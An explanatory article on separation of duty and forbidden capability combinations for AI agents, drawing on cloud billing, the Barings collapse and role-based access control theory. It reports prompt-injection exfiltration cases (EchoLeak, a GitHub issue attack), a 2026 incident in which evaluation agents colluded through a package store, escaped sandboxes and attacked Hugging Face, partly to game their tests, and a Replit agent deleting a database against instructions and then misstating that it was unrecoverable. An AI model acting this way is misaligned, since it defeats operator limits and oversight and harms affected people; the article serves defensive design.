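# Separation of duty and forbidden capability combinations for autonomous agents

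## Why permissions that are safe apart can be unsafe together

Separation of duty requires at least a stated number of different parties to complete a sensitive task. Banks and armies practised it, sometimes calling it the two-man rule, before computer scientists adopted it in the 1970s. In a computer system, it becomes a rule about permissions. A permission is a right to perform one operation on one resource, such as reading a file or starting a machine. Some permissions allow little harm individually but a great deal when one party has several of them. A set that no single party may hold or use together is called a forbidden combination, or a forbidden pair if it has two members. In 2025 and 2026, developers began to write such rules for agents, which are programs, usually driven by a language model, that choose and carry out actions through tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a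 cloud provider's interface.

In a hypothetical example, a company rents machines by the hour from a cloud provider and has agents manage them. One agent can deploy, meaning it can start machines and run programs on them. If it starts far too many, the loss stops at a spending limit that someone else has set. Another agent can administer billing. It can raise the limit as high as it likes, but it can't start machines, so raising the limit spends no money by itself. An agent with both permissions can raise the limit whenever it reaches it and keep spending, and it can switch off the alert that would have told a person. Neither permission has changed, but spending past the limit no longer needs a second party's consent. Examining each permission separately would miss this, so a formal model of the example has to track the two together.

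### The example on a real cloud

Google Cloud is a fair test of the example because its *Cloud Billing access control and permissions* presents billing roles as a way to "enforce separation of duties". A role is a named bundle of permissions. Customers grant roles rather than granting permissions directly.

The role closest to "administer billing" is Billing Account Administrator. Google Cloud's *Access control for Cloud Billing APIs* lists permissions that let its holder create, change and delete budgets, configure spending caps, and decide who else has a role on the billing account. None of the listed permissions allows starting a virtual machine, which is consistent with the example. But some allow placing procurement orders and buying compute commitments, which are promises to pay for a certain amount of use over a term. An agent with this role alone can therefore still spend money.

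The permission to deploy is also less limited in practice than in the example. An ordinary Google Cloud budget doesn't stop spending by itself. It sends email when costs pass chosen percentages, and a customer who wants more has to connect a program that acts on the notice, for instance by disabling billing, according to Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts*. Google announced hard caps in April 2026 and opened a public preview on 27 July, according to 武井's *Spend cap budgetsで意図しない課金を防ぐ*, a post on a Google Cloud reseller's blog. Each cap covers one service in one project (Google's unit for grouping resources), and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* lists four eligible services, two for AI models and two for running code on demand. Ordinary virtual machines are not among them, so an agent can start those without any spend cap applying.

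Anyone who can edit an ordinary budget can stop its alert emails by removing the thresholds. The alerts on a capped budget can't be silenced this way, because notices go to every billing administrator and project owner at 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the amount, and nobody can change the recipients. An agent with both abilities could lift such a cap, but a person would probably find out. It might do better to delete the budget early, because Google blocks deletion only while the cap is in force.

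In Google Cloud, Project Owner and Project Editor, two broad roles over everything in a project, let their holders create, change and delete that project's budgets without any permission on the billing account. The billing side can make an ordinary single-project budget read-only for project users, but this isn't automatic. An agent with the Editor role may therefore have a weak form of both the ability to deploy and the ability to configure the spend cap, through one grant whose name doesn't mention billing. Someone can also remove the cap without any budget permission by moving the project to another billing account. The old account's caps on the project then disappear, and Google Cloud lifts any cap already in force. The move takes one permission on the billing account and one on the project, so a rule that forbade combining "deploy" with "configure spend cap" would miss it.

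It helps to separate permissions from capabilities. A capability is the ability to bring about a kind of effect, and one or more permissions or tools can confer it. For example, an agent on Google Cloud has the capability to remove the spending limit if it can configure the cap, delete the budget or move the project. Operating-system research uses the word differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its bearer's right to an object. A principal is the party that receives permissions, and may be a person, a program or an agent. According to the same paper, the principal is therefore the unit of accountability, to which the system attributes actions. Delegation is the passing of some of one principal's authority to another.

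### Four ways of failing

Unsafe combinations go wrong in different ways, and the differences matter because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

In the oldest kind of unsafe combination, one party both does a thing and approves it. The standard example is ordering and paying, which David Clark and David Wilson described in 1987 and Li, Tripunitara and Bizri retell in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*. A firm orders goods, matches the invoice to the order, checks that the goods have arrived and match the invoice, and authorises payment. A clerk who can both order and pay can send money to a friend for goods that nobody wanted. The payment is still approved and the paperwork looks complete, but no second person has judged the purchase. For agents, the equivalent is both writing and running code. *L3M* (2026), which presents a runtime for agents, includes a pattern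 in which one agent builds a program but cannot run it, and another runs it but cannot change it. The runtime does not require the use of this pattern.

An agent that can both read private files and send messages to outsiders can leak those files, even if each permission was properly approved. Either permission alone is safe in this respect, because a leak requires both private data and a way to send it out. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "confinement" for the goal of letting a borrowed program use data without being able to release it. The combination is more dangerous in agents because of prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. An outsider who can get a paragraph into the agent's inbox may then be able to use both permissions without holding either. The staged build in *L3M* keeps the two apart. The stage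 that fetches packages from the network sees only public files, and the stages that build and run the program have no network access.

Deploying and administering billing form a third kind of combination, in which an agent can both act and remove the limit on its actions. The limit still applies to everyone else, but it doesn't constrain the agent that can change it. This kind overlaps with self-approval, since raising your own spending limit is arguably a way of approving your own spending. But an approval covers one action at a time, whereas a lifted limit stays lifted for later actions.

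The last kind of unsafe combination is being able to both create a program and empower it. Programs in a cloud run under their own identities, each with its own permissions. A principal that can start a program and choose a stronger identity for it decides what the program does, so it can make use of permissions it does not have. Even a complete list of the principal's permissions therefore understates what it can do. *L3M* includes a partial safeguard, which is that an agent can issue grants to the agents it creates but never to itself. This stops an agent from directly increasing its own permissions. To stop it from gaining the same power indirectly, the system must also prevent a parent from granting more than it has, since a powerful child that follows its parent's instructions is nearly as useful to the parent as having the child's permissions.

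### Why least privilege does not settle the matter

Least privilege, the usual advice about permissions, does not necessarily prevent forbidden combinations, because a single job may require permissions that are unsafe together. The principle is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in 1975, and Google Cloud gives its customers the same advice today.

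Least privilege does not always prevent forbidden combinations, because a task may need every permission in one. Suppose a company asks one agent to keep a web shop running through a busy week and to adjust the budget as traffic grows. The agent needs the right to deploy and the right to change the budget, so someone who applies least privilege correctly will grant both, even though the combination is forbidden. Least privilege limits an agent to the permissions its task needs, whereas separation of duty restricts which tasks one party may carry out alone. An agent can also satisfy separation of duty but violate least privilege, if it holds unnecessary permissions that are harmless together.

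Separation of duty gives a reason to judge a task too wide for one party, which the least-privilege rule "no more than the task needs" does not. A defender of least privilege may be right that the company drew the task too widely and that a properly narrow task would never need both permissions, but that judgement relies on separation of duty. The two principles also call for different repairs. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of who can do what in agent systems, describes a review step that removes no route to an operation but adds a required reviewer to every route that passes through the step. The agent has no fewer permissions than before, but it can no longer complete those routes alone.

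*SoK* (2025), a study of the gap between what agents may do and what can be trusted of them, proves that no verifier can determine in advance, for every agent, whether it will stay within its permissions on all inputs. This counts against giving one agent both permissions and relying on general verification instead of splitting the task. To see why, suppose such a verifier existed. For any program and input, we could build an agent that runs the program on that input and then performs a forbidden deletion if the run finishes. The verifier's verdict on this agent would reveal whether the program finishes, which is the halting problem, and no general method can solve it. The theorem applies to all software, not just language models. It does not rule out verifying particular agents, or using a gate that refuses a forbidden call when the agent makes it.

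### Where the idea comes from

Li and colleagues trace the first appearance of separation of duty in computer security to the same 1975 paper, which calls it separation of privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder observe that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one, a point they credit to Roger Needham in 1973. Once the lock is closed, different people, organisations or programs can each keep one key, so that "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Their examples are a bank's safe-deposit box and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

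Clark and Wilson came to the idea from commerce, and for a different reason. They wanted to guard against fraud and error in business records, and they named two mechanisms for doing so. The first, well-formed transactions, are fixed procedures for changing data that keep the records consistent with one another but can't ensure that they match the world. A ledger may balance and still list goods that never arrived, and the computer has no sensors in the warehouse to detect this. The second mechanism, as Li and colleagues quote it, is to split each operation into parts and have a different person carry out each part. If a buyer records a fictitious order, the person at the loading dock will see no crates, and the mismatch between their entries will show that something is wrong even if nobody suspected the buyer.

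Needham's argument depends on two keyholders who can't both be fooled by the same deception, and Clark and Wilson's depends on two people who observe independently, so their reports can disagree. Two clerks who copy from the same sheet satisfy a rule requiring two clerks but give the firm almost none of the protection.

### When the holder is an agent

With human staff, separation of duty mainly guards against dishonesty. It makes fraud harder because a dishonest buyer has to find an accomplice willing to risk a job. An agent can do the same damage without being dishonest. It can make a mistake, be misled by injected text, or pursue a goal nobody intended, for example by treating the spending limit as an obstacle to keeping a service running. TechRadar's *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?* reports a warning from the security firm Forcepoint that a badly configured automation or a long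 session can run up a large cloud bill without any attacker. This is a vendor's warning, not a measurement, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary.

A missing check costs more when an agent holds both permissions, because agents act faster than people. Google Cloud says that actual costs usually reach its reports within a day but sometimes take longer. A person who deploys and also runs the billing account might do limited damage in that time, but an agent can spend and raise the limit many times before the first figures appear.

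Across the literature, I think copying is the harder problem, because it undermines the counting that separation of duty depends on.

An operator can run one model under two account names, and the system will record two principals. If both copies have the same instructions and read the same poisoned document, one deception may mislead both, which requiring a second approver was meant to prevent. They may also share a single view of the records, so neither can contradict the other the way loading dock staff can contradict a buyer about what was delivered.

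Agents can also get around a two-party requirement by cooperating. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) quotes an earlier analysis, which notes that a human cannot approve their own request but "agents can, by routing through each other". If one agent may approve another's work, an agent can have a second agent approve its request, and every log entry will still show two names. *L3M* avoids this for a few steps by reserving them for people. For example, only a human can give a build recipe final approval. This ensures that the second party is not another copy of the first, but the agents have to wait for someone to read what they have sent.

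## Recorded cases of one party holding both halves

### Barings

Barings, Britain's oldest merchant bank, collapsed on 26 February 1995 because of trading losses at its Singapore subsidiary. The subsidiary had lost the money on exchanges in Singapore and Japan, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Nick Leeson joined the subsidiary in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He also ran the back office, which processed the paperwork for the trades, so he controlled both the trading record and the second record that should have shown if something was wrong with it.

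Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, presented the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to the House of Commons that July. He put the accumulated loss at more than £20 million by the end of 1993, more than £200 million a year later, and £827 million after the collapse (Hansard, 1995). Someone else could easily have run the back office, as Barings' internal auditors recommended in 1994, but the bank didn't make the change.

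If Barings had separated trading from settlement in 1992, Leeson would have needed an accomplice or a way to keep deceiving whoever settled his trades. Separating them even at the end of 1994 might have prevented most of the loss, since about three-quarters of it came in the last two months. But Leeson was the general manager in Singapore, and a back-office manager who reported to him would have satisfied the rule without providing much of a check.

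A second party, in London, already supplied most of the money that funded the losses, without independently checking the requests or matching them to any known trades. Managers seem to have believed that they were lending to clients, but they never asked why they had apparently lent more than £300 million against collateral of about £31 million. A report quoted by The Independent concluded that until February 1995 Barings could probably have averted the collapse by timely action, above all by promptly investigating Leeson's funding requests. The funding therefore involved two parties, as a two-party rule would require, but the second learned nothing from taking part.

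### Private data, outsiders' text and a way out

For agents, the equivalent combination usually has three parts: access to private data, exposure to text written by outsiders, and a way to send data out. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a classification of agent platforms, argues that when an agent has all three, prompt injection becomes a way around authorisation. Security researchers published two well-known examples in 2025.

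Aim Labs disclosed the first, EchoLeak, in June. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for the assistant. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering an unrelated question, it could place private material in a web address that the employee's software opened without a click. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers were affected.

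A rule against the three-part combination would have stopped EchoLeak only if the person writing the rule had recognised that Copilot could send data outside the company. Copilot had no explicit permission to do so. It gained that capability from the way its answers were displayed on screen, so a reviewer reading a list of permissions could easily have found two members of the combination and missed the third. It would have been safer to separate the other two, with one component reading mail from outside and another, with no access to that mail, reading the company's private files. This would make the assistant less useful, since people often want an answer that draws on both.

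Invariant Labs had published the other example in May. It concerned GitHub's tool server, which lets an agent work with the code repositories in a user's account. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The researchers posted an issue containing instructions, then had an agent look through the repository's issues. The agent read the user's private repositories and published information from them in a proposed change to the public one. This was a demonstration on repositories the researchers had set up, so nobody lost anything.

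In this case one access token supplied all three capabilities, so a check for two suspicious grants would have found only a single ordinary one. Invariant Labs suggested confining an agent to one repository per session. That rule would have stopped the demonstrated attack if something other than the model had enforced it, because an agent that had opened the public repository could not then have opened a private one. The rule also prevents legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as updating a program and the private library it uses.

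### The Hugging Face incident

No single agent held the whole combination in the July 2026 incident. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents. The agents could still install software packages from an internal store running a product called Artifactory.

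The store let the agents talk to one another. In May, during earlier training runs, agents had begun leaving notes in it. They didn't need to exploit any flaw to do this, because OpenAI had given them all a credential for fetching packages, and it also let them leave notes. In early July, after agents had compromised the store and it had stopped working, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads. Within days, agents were leaving messages in folder names instead. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they could do this with the minimal permissions needed to install packages, because the store was not designed to keep its users' activity separate. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

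About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. They had reached the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in the store. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the rest. Another agent reproduced a weakness the first had found and posted the method. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to use it.

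According to OpenAI, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and obtained production credentials and some internal data. METR judged that the agents on the board reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

A rule that checked one agent at a time would have found only permission to install packages. Detecting the danger would have required a rule that treated the agents as a group able to pool their findings, and that counted package installation as a communication channel, which OpenAI had not intended it to be.

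The store held two capabilities that OpenAI could have kept apart. It accepted requests from agents that were supposed to be isolated, and it could fetch material from outside. A rule forbidding any service from doing both would have closed the route the agents used, though they might have found another, and OpenAI would have had to fill the store with packages in advance. OpenAI has since moved in this direction. It removed Artifactory from the research environment and now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, even indirectly, except through a restricted service that supplies cached material. It has also added controls meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits.

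Requiring a second agent's approval would probably not have helped, because an approver from the same population would likely have said yes. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90 per cent quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they wanted to help their peers.

People could also have stopped it. On 27 June an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run that was using the store as a message board and as a way into the network, but on-call staff advised that the responders didn't need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of the store and took it offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. As at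 Barings, a second party had some of the evidence and didn't act on it.

### When one permission is enough

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to recover it.

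A rule against combinations would not have prevented this, because the agent needed only permission to change the live database. It could have deleted the data just as easily without the ability to write code, so the danger didn't come from combining development of the application with its operation. Firms do often give those two jobs to different people, and Replit's own remedy was to separate development databases from production ones.

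Least privilege would address this case more directly, by denying the agent write access to live data during development. Requiring a person to confirm each deletion would too. That confirmation is a form of separation of duty, but it applies to one dangerous operation regardless of what else the agent can do. A policy that only forbade pairs of capabilities would have allowed the deletion.

### What case reports cannot show

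People write case reports about harm, or about harm that a researcher has shown to be possible. They rarely report cases where one party held both halves and did no harm, such as a small firm's bookkeeper who both ordered and paid for goods for thirty years without stealing. Recorded cases therefore can't show how often a combination leads to trouble, and without that figure it is hard to say whether a rule against the combination would prevent enough harm to justify the work it blocks.

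METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments involved in the Hugging Face incident, so only a small minority joined the board. Many of the others presumably had the same access to the store, but METR analysed only agents that took part, so it can't compare the two groups. OpenAI's figures suggest that an agent's task strongly affected whether it joined. The 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for another way to complete them.

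It is also hard to tell whether the missing rule caused the collapse. Opening a House of Lords debate, Lord Eatwell cited the Barings inquiry's list of three factors, which included "a total management failure" as well as Leeson's concealed trading (Hansard, 1995). The subsidiary's auditor, Coopers and Lybrand Singapore, had judged its controls satisfactory for 1994. Barings ignored its internal auditors and lent without asking questions, so it might also have ignored a separate back-office manager. The inquiry could not determine whether Leeson acted alone, partly because of legal obstacles to getting documents from Singapore and partly because he declined to co-operate. If he had help, separating the jobs would have been a weaker safeguard than it appears.

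OpenAI likewise blames several things: impossible tasks, models that would persist for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. Only the messages depended on the permission to use the store. The two accounts also differ about motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, whereas METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The motive affects the choice of remedy, because hiding the answers more carefully would do little to stop agents from investigating the scorer.

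METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises and had more than a thousand transcripts, but relied heavily on AI agents to read them. It could not run the model that led the attack, and its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. With that access, investigators could give the same agents the same impossible tasks, with and without a shared store, and count how many attacked anything.

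## Theory of static rules: who may hold what

The simplest way to forbid a combination is to control who holds which permissions. In static separation of duty, an administrator decides in advance what each party may hold, so the system doesn't need to monitor what they do afterwards. Much of the theory dates from 1996 to 2007, when researchers were thinking of company employees. The mathematics applies equally to agents, as long as each agent counts as a separate user.

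Most of this work assumes that users get their permissions through roles, an idea that *Role-Based Access Control* (Sandhu, 1997) dates to the beginning of multi-user computing. In 1996 Sandhu and three colleagues published RBAC96, which became the best-known model of this kind. *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control* (Crampton, 2003) describes the model as having users, roles and permissions, a list of which users belong to which roles, and a list of which permissions each role carries. Roles also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role includes all the permissions of its junior roles. For example, a cardiologist role might include all the permissions of a general doctor role.

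The most common constraint in RBAC96 is a set of mutually exclusive roles, and a user may belong to at most one of them. "Role-Based Access Control Models" says that this "supports separation of duties". It does not guarantee it, because keeping two roles apart helps only if the dangerous permissions are in those roles and nowhere else.

### The policy and the constraint

Li and colleagues therefore define the goal separately from the means of reaching it. The goal is a k-of-n policy, which lists the n permissions that a sensitive task needs and sets a number k from 2 to n. A system satisfies the policy if no k − 1 users together hold all n permissions, so completing the task takes at least k users. A forbidden pair is the smallest case, with k and n both equal to 2.

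The means of enforcing the policy is a mutual-exclusion constraint, which lists m roles and bars any user from belonging to t or more of them, where t is again at least 2 and at most m. The constraint limits each user's memberships separately and doesn't mention permissions. The policy is about what a group of users could do together, and it would make sense in a system with no roles.

The two are easy to confuse because they can look similar when written down. The American standard for role-based access control, ANSI's *Information Technology* (2004), gives the example of an organisation that lets no user hold three of the four roles in its purchasing function. Under this rule, a purchase takes only two people, not three, because each may hold two of the roles. In general, if nobody may hold t of the m roles, each user can hold at most t − 1 of them, so covering all m takes at least m/(t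 − 1) users, rounded up. To require a third person, the organisation could pick three of the four roles and let each user hold only one of those.

### A purchase that should take three people

Li and colleagues illustrate the definitions with Clark and Wilson's purchasing task, giving each of its four steps a permission: order, invoice, goods (confirming delivery) and payment. One of the firm's policies requires at least three users for the four permissions together, and another requires two users for ordering and payment. The firm needs both because, under the first alone, one person could order the goods and pay for them while two colleagues handled the invoice and the delivery.

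In the firm, the Engineering and Quality roles both include the order permission. Accounting has the invoice permission, Warehouse the goods permission and Finance the payment permission. Three people hold these roles.

| User | Roles | Permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Warehouse, Finance | goods, payment |
| Bob | Accounting, Quality | invoice, order |
| Carl | Engineering | order |

The order-and-payment policy is satisfied, because only Alice can authorise payment and she can't order. The three-person policy is violated, because Alice and Bob hold all four permissions between them. Bob could order goods from a friend and record the invoice, and Alice could confirm a delivery that never came and then pay. A reviewer who looked at one user at a time would probably miss this, since nobody holds more than two of the four.

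To enforce both policies, Li and colleagues propose three constraints. The first is that no user may hold more than one of Warehouse, Accounting and Finance, so three different people must handle the goods, the invoice and the payment. The other two are that no user may hold both Engineering and Finance, or both Quality and Finance, so nobody who can order goods can also pay for them. Alice breaks the first constraint because she holds both Warehouse and Finance. (The paper gives her second role as Accounting here, a slip that doesn't affect the result.) The firm can fix the problem without new hires if it moves the Warehouse role from Alice to Carl.

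These constraints also forbid some safe arrangements. If one person held Warehouse and Accounting, another held Engineering and a third held Finance, a purchase would still take all three people, and the person ordering would not be the person paying. The constraint on Warehouse, Accounting and Finance would nevertheless forbid this arrangement. The firm could apply the one-role limit to a different three of the four roles, but that would rule out some other safe arrangement. Li and colleagues prove that if a task needs n roles and each role has at least one member, exclusions can match the requirement exactly only when k is 2 or n. For values in between, constraints strong enough to enforce the requirement also forbid some safe assignments.

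### How hard the rules are to check

An administrator could ignore role constraints and check the policy itself after every change. Li and colleagues show that this check is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that a violation is easy to confirm once someone points it out, but no known method always finds a violation quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. An administrator who is given the k − 1 users can confirm the violation by pooling their permissions, but finding those users may mean searching through a great many groups.

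The proof relies on the set cover problem, which is to decide, given some items and bundles of those items, whether B of the bundles together contain every item. To turn this into a question about permissions, each item becomes a permission, each bundle becomes a user who holds the permissions in it, and k becomes B + 1. The policy then fails exactly when some B users together hold every permission. A fast way to check every policy would therefore also solve set cover quickly, and nobody has found a fast general method for set cover.

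The check is easy for small k. With k = 2, a program checks whether any single user holds all n permissions. With k = 3, it checks whether any pair of users holds them all between them. Li and colleagues cite a case study of a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles. Checking every group there would mean examining 40,000 individuals for k = 2, about 800 million pairs for k = 3, and more than ten trillion groups of three for k = 4. The program could save a lot of work by ignoring users who hold none of the listed permissions. Since the most common policies have k = 2, the result about the general case matters less in practice than it may seem.

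Checking role constraints is always fast. For each user and each constraint, a program counts how many of the listed roles the user belongs to. When someone joins a new role, the program only has to recount for that person. This speed is a good reason to use role constraints, but it does not guarantee that the constraints enforce the policy. They do if every assignment of users to roles that satisfies the constraints also satisfies the policy.

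Li and colleagues prove that answering this is also coNP-complete, even in arguably the simplest setting, where each constraint excludes one pair of roles and the policy only stops a single user from holding n permissions. They call the result "quite surprising" because systems had relied on such constraints for years.

The difficulty comes from the number of ways to obtain each permission. To get all n permissions, a user needs a role that carries each one, and no two of the chosen roles may exclude each other. Choosing Engineering for one permission may rule out the best role for another. The proof starts from a logic puzzle with true-or-false variables and turns each variable into a role, which the user joins if the variable is true. For each rule that at least one of three variables must be true, the proof creates a permission that all three roles carry. If two variables can't both be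 true, their roles are made exclusive. A user can then collect every permission exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is NP-complete.

For a single forbidden pair, though, the check is easy. Suppose a user could hold both the order and payment permissions without breaking an exclusion. That user must have a role that carries the order permission and a role that carries the payment permission, possibly the same one. Removing the user's other roles, except any that these two include through the hierarchy, can't break an exclusion, so it is enough to consider users with just those one or two roles. A program can list every role that carries each permission, directly or through the hierarchy, and the constraints enforce the policy if they forbid every combination.

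The purchasing example has only two combinations to test, Engineering with Finance and Quality with Finance, and the constraints forbid both. If ten roles carried each of the two permissions, there would be 100 combinations. With ten permissions and ten roles for each, there could be ten billion, so the work grows quickly with the number of permissions.

Verification is usually practical even for long lists. Li and colleagues show how to translate the question into satisfiability, a standard logic problem for which existing programs solve most instances efficiently. The check needs repeating only when the hierarchy changes or a role gains one of the permissions in the policy, which happens less often than people join roles.

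The number of combinations may be a bigger problem for a person writing the rules than the time it takes to check each one. A system with 100 permissions has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. A computer can check them all, but someone has to decide which are dangerous. At a minute each, the pairs would take about two working weeks and the triples more than a year. Looking only at pairs would miss cases like EchoLeak, where the danger came from three capabilities together.

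Li and colleagues' procedure avoids most of this work. It starts from a sensitive task, lists the permissions the task needs, and then sets the number of users. This suits tasks the firm already knows about, such as purchasing. It works less well for finding combinations that serve no legitimate task, such as those that let an agent send private files to a stranger, because a firm would not list that among its business processes.

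### When other roles carry the same permissions

Richard Kuhn, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied a related problem in *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), ten years before the journal version of Li and colleagues' paper. He calls a system safe if no user holds every permission that a protected task requires, which is Li and colleagues' policy with k = 2.

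Kuhn gives an example of how separation can fail even when the system correctly enforces role exclusion. Roles P and Q are mutually exclusive, and Q carries permissions b and c. Role R also carries b, and role S also carries c. A member of P can't join Q, but can get both permissions by joining R and S.

Kuhn's remedy is complete exclusion. If a role belongs to an exclusive pair, no other role may carry any of its permissions. He proves that this keeps the system safe, provided that the administrator splits the task's permissions among mutually exclusive roles and lets no user belong to two of them. Each of the task's permissions then comes from only one role, so a user who held them all would have to belong to mutually exclusive roles.

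Complete exclusion also removes what makes policies with k = 2 hard to check, because nobody can choose among several roles to get a permission. Policies with larger k can still be hard to check. Li and colleagues show this for k = 4, even when each permission has its own role, by comparing the problem to colouring a map with three colours. Each role is a country, two exclusive roles share a border, and the three users are the colours. The users can cover all the roles without breaking an exclusion exactly when three colours are enough for the map.

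Kuhn also considers a weaker requirement, partial exclusion, in which exclusive roles may share permissions as long as each has at least one that the other lacks. He proves that mutual exclusion can't make a system safe unless it meets this requirement. But meeting it isn't enough, because other roles may still supply the missing permissions, as R and S did.

The purchasing firm does not meet the stricter standard, because Engineering and Quality both have the permission to order. For such cases, Kuhn suggests giving the permission its own role, which other roles can inherit. The firm could create an Ordering role, make it junior to both Engineering and Quality, and exclude it from Finance. This single exclusion would replace two and automatically cover any role that later needed to order goods.

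Exclusion also rules out some common, powerful roles. Kuhn shows that no role can be senior to both members of an exclusive pair, so a system with any exclusive roles can't have a "root" role that includes all the others. Google Cloud's Project Editor poses a similar problem because it lets an agent both deploy and change the project's budgets. Li and colleagues point out that if one role carries every permission in a policy, no exclusion between roles can enforce that policy, because the holder doesn't need a second role. The administrator has to split the role or stop assigning it.

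### What the standard calls separation of duty

In the 2004 American standard, which ANSI now lists as historical, "static separation of duty" means a mutual-exclusion constraint on role membership, and "dynamic separation of duty" means a constraint on the roles a user activates in a session (one period of work in the system). Li and colleagues object that these names confuse the mechanism with the goal. Simon and Zurko had already observed in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (1997) that "separation of duty" seemed to have no single accepted meaning.

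The difference in terminology has practical consequences. Suppose the purchasing firm has moved the Warehouse role to Carl, who also holds Engineering, and both of its policies are satisfied. An administrator later adds the payment permission to Warehouse so that staff there can pay couriers. Carl can now order goods and pay for them, although nobody has changed roles and all three constraints still hold. If the firm's software reports on "static separation of duty" in the standard's sense, it will report no violation. The firm can catch the problem only if it has also written down the policy and checks the constraints against it whenever a role gains a permission.

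A role hierarchy can also let users bypass an exclusion constraint. In *A Critique of the ANSI Standard on Role Based Access Control*, Li, Byun and Bertino consider a senior role that includes two mutually exclusive roles. If the system gives its holder the permissions of both but doesn't count the holder as a member of either, the constraint never applies. The standard avoids this for static constraints by counting inherited membership. For dynamic constraints, its detailed specification checks only the roles that a user has explicitly activated, so a user can activate two senior roles and use the permissions of two mutually exclusive junior roles. Li, Byun and Bertino recommend activating junior roles automatically along with their seniors, so that the check includes them.

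The standard also defines a user as a human being. It says this is for simplicity and that the concept could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents". The extension is formally easy, but separation may not work as well for agents. The standard says organisations make collusion less likely by giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests, and copies of one model may not differ in either way.

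### Why a session is too short

A constraint that applies only within a session does not enforce separation of duty. Li and colleagues show why with the purchasing task. Suppose Bob holds one role that can order and another that can pay, and the system forbids him to activate both in the same session. He can place an order in one session, end it, and pay for the order in a new session. He has then completed the purchase alone without violating the constraint.

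In this model each session belongs to one user, so a task that needs two users requires at least two sessions. A constraint that applies to only one session at a time can't detect whether the same person ran both.

The standard's text describes limits on the roles that a user may activate "within or across" sessions, which might stop Bob from having both roles active at once in two open sessions, but the formula that follows tests each session separately. Even if the limit applied across sessions, Bob could close one session and then activate the other role in a new one.

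The standard's own example works better than Bob's. A cashier may also be a cashier supervisor, who can approve corrections to an open cash drawer. To act as supervisor, the cashier has to drop the cashier role, which forces the drawer to close, so cashiers can't approve corrections to their own open drawers. This protection depends on the drawer closing. An order stays open for payment after the session ends, so switching roles doesn't provide the same protection.

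Li and colleagues argue that session constraints really serve least privilege, which the standard lists as one of their purposes. Someone who has activated only the ordering role can't make a payment by accident, and neither can a malicious program running in that session. Kuhn wrote that exclusion at run time gives safety only within a single session. He suggested it for organisations too small to divide permissions strictly, with audits afterwards to check that staff had kept the duties separate.

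Invariant Labs proposed limiting coding agents to one repository per session. This rule has a similar weakness if an agent can carry anything, such as notes, from one session to the next. The agent could read an outsider's instructions in a public repository, save them, and follow them in a later session that has access to a private one.

### A language for static rules

Crampton wanted administrators to be able to write separation-of-duty rules without formal logic. In his language, a constraint has three parts: a scope, a set and a context. To forbid anyone from holding both the Engineering and Finance roles, the scope is all users, the set is those two roles, and the context is static. For each user, the constraint defines a "bad" set of assignments, such as Carl in Engineering and Carl in Finance. The system enforces the constraint by preventing any complete bad set from occurring.

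The set can contain permissions instead of roles. An administrator can then forbid any user from holding both the order and payment permissions, whichever roles grant them. This handles Kuhn's example of roles R and S without requiring complete exclusion, and it would also have detected Carl's conflict when the Warehouse role gained the payment permission.

A constraint can apply to only some users. Crampton suggests creating a role with no permissions to mark out a group of people, then applying a constraint to its members. A company could do this to apply stricter rules to its agents than to its staff. A constraint's set of roles can also contain a single role, which bars the group from that role entirely. This could keep agents out of a role as broad as Project Editor, which no exclusion between roles can make safe.

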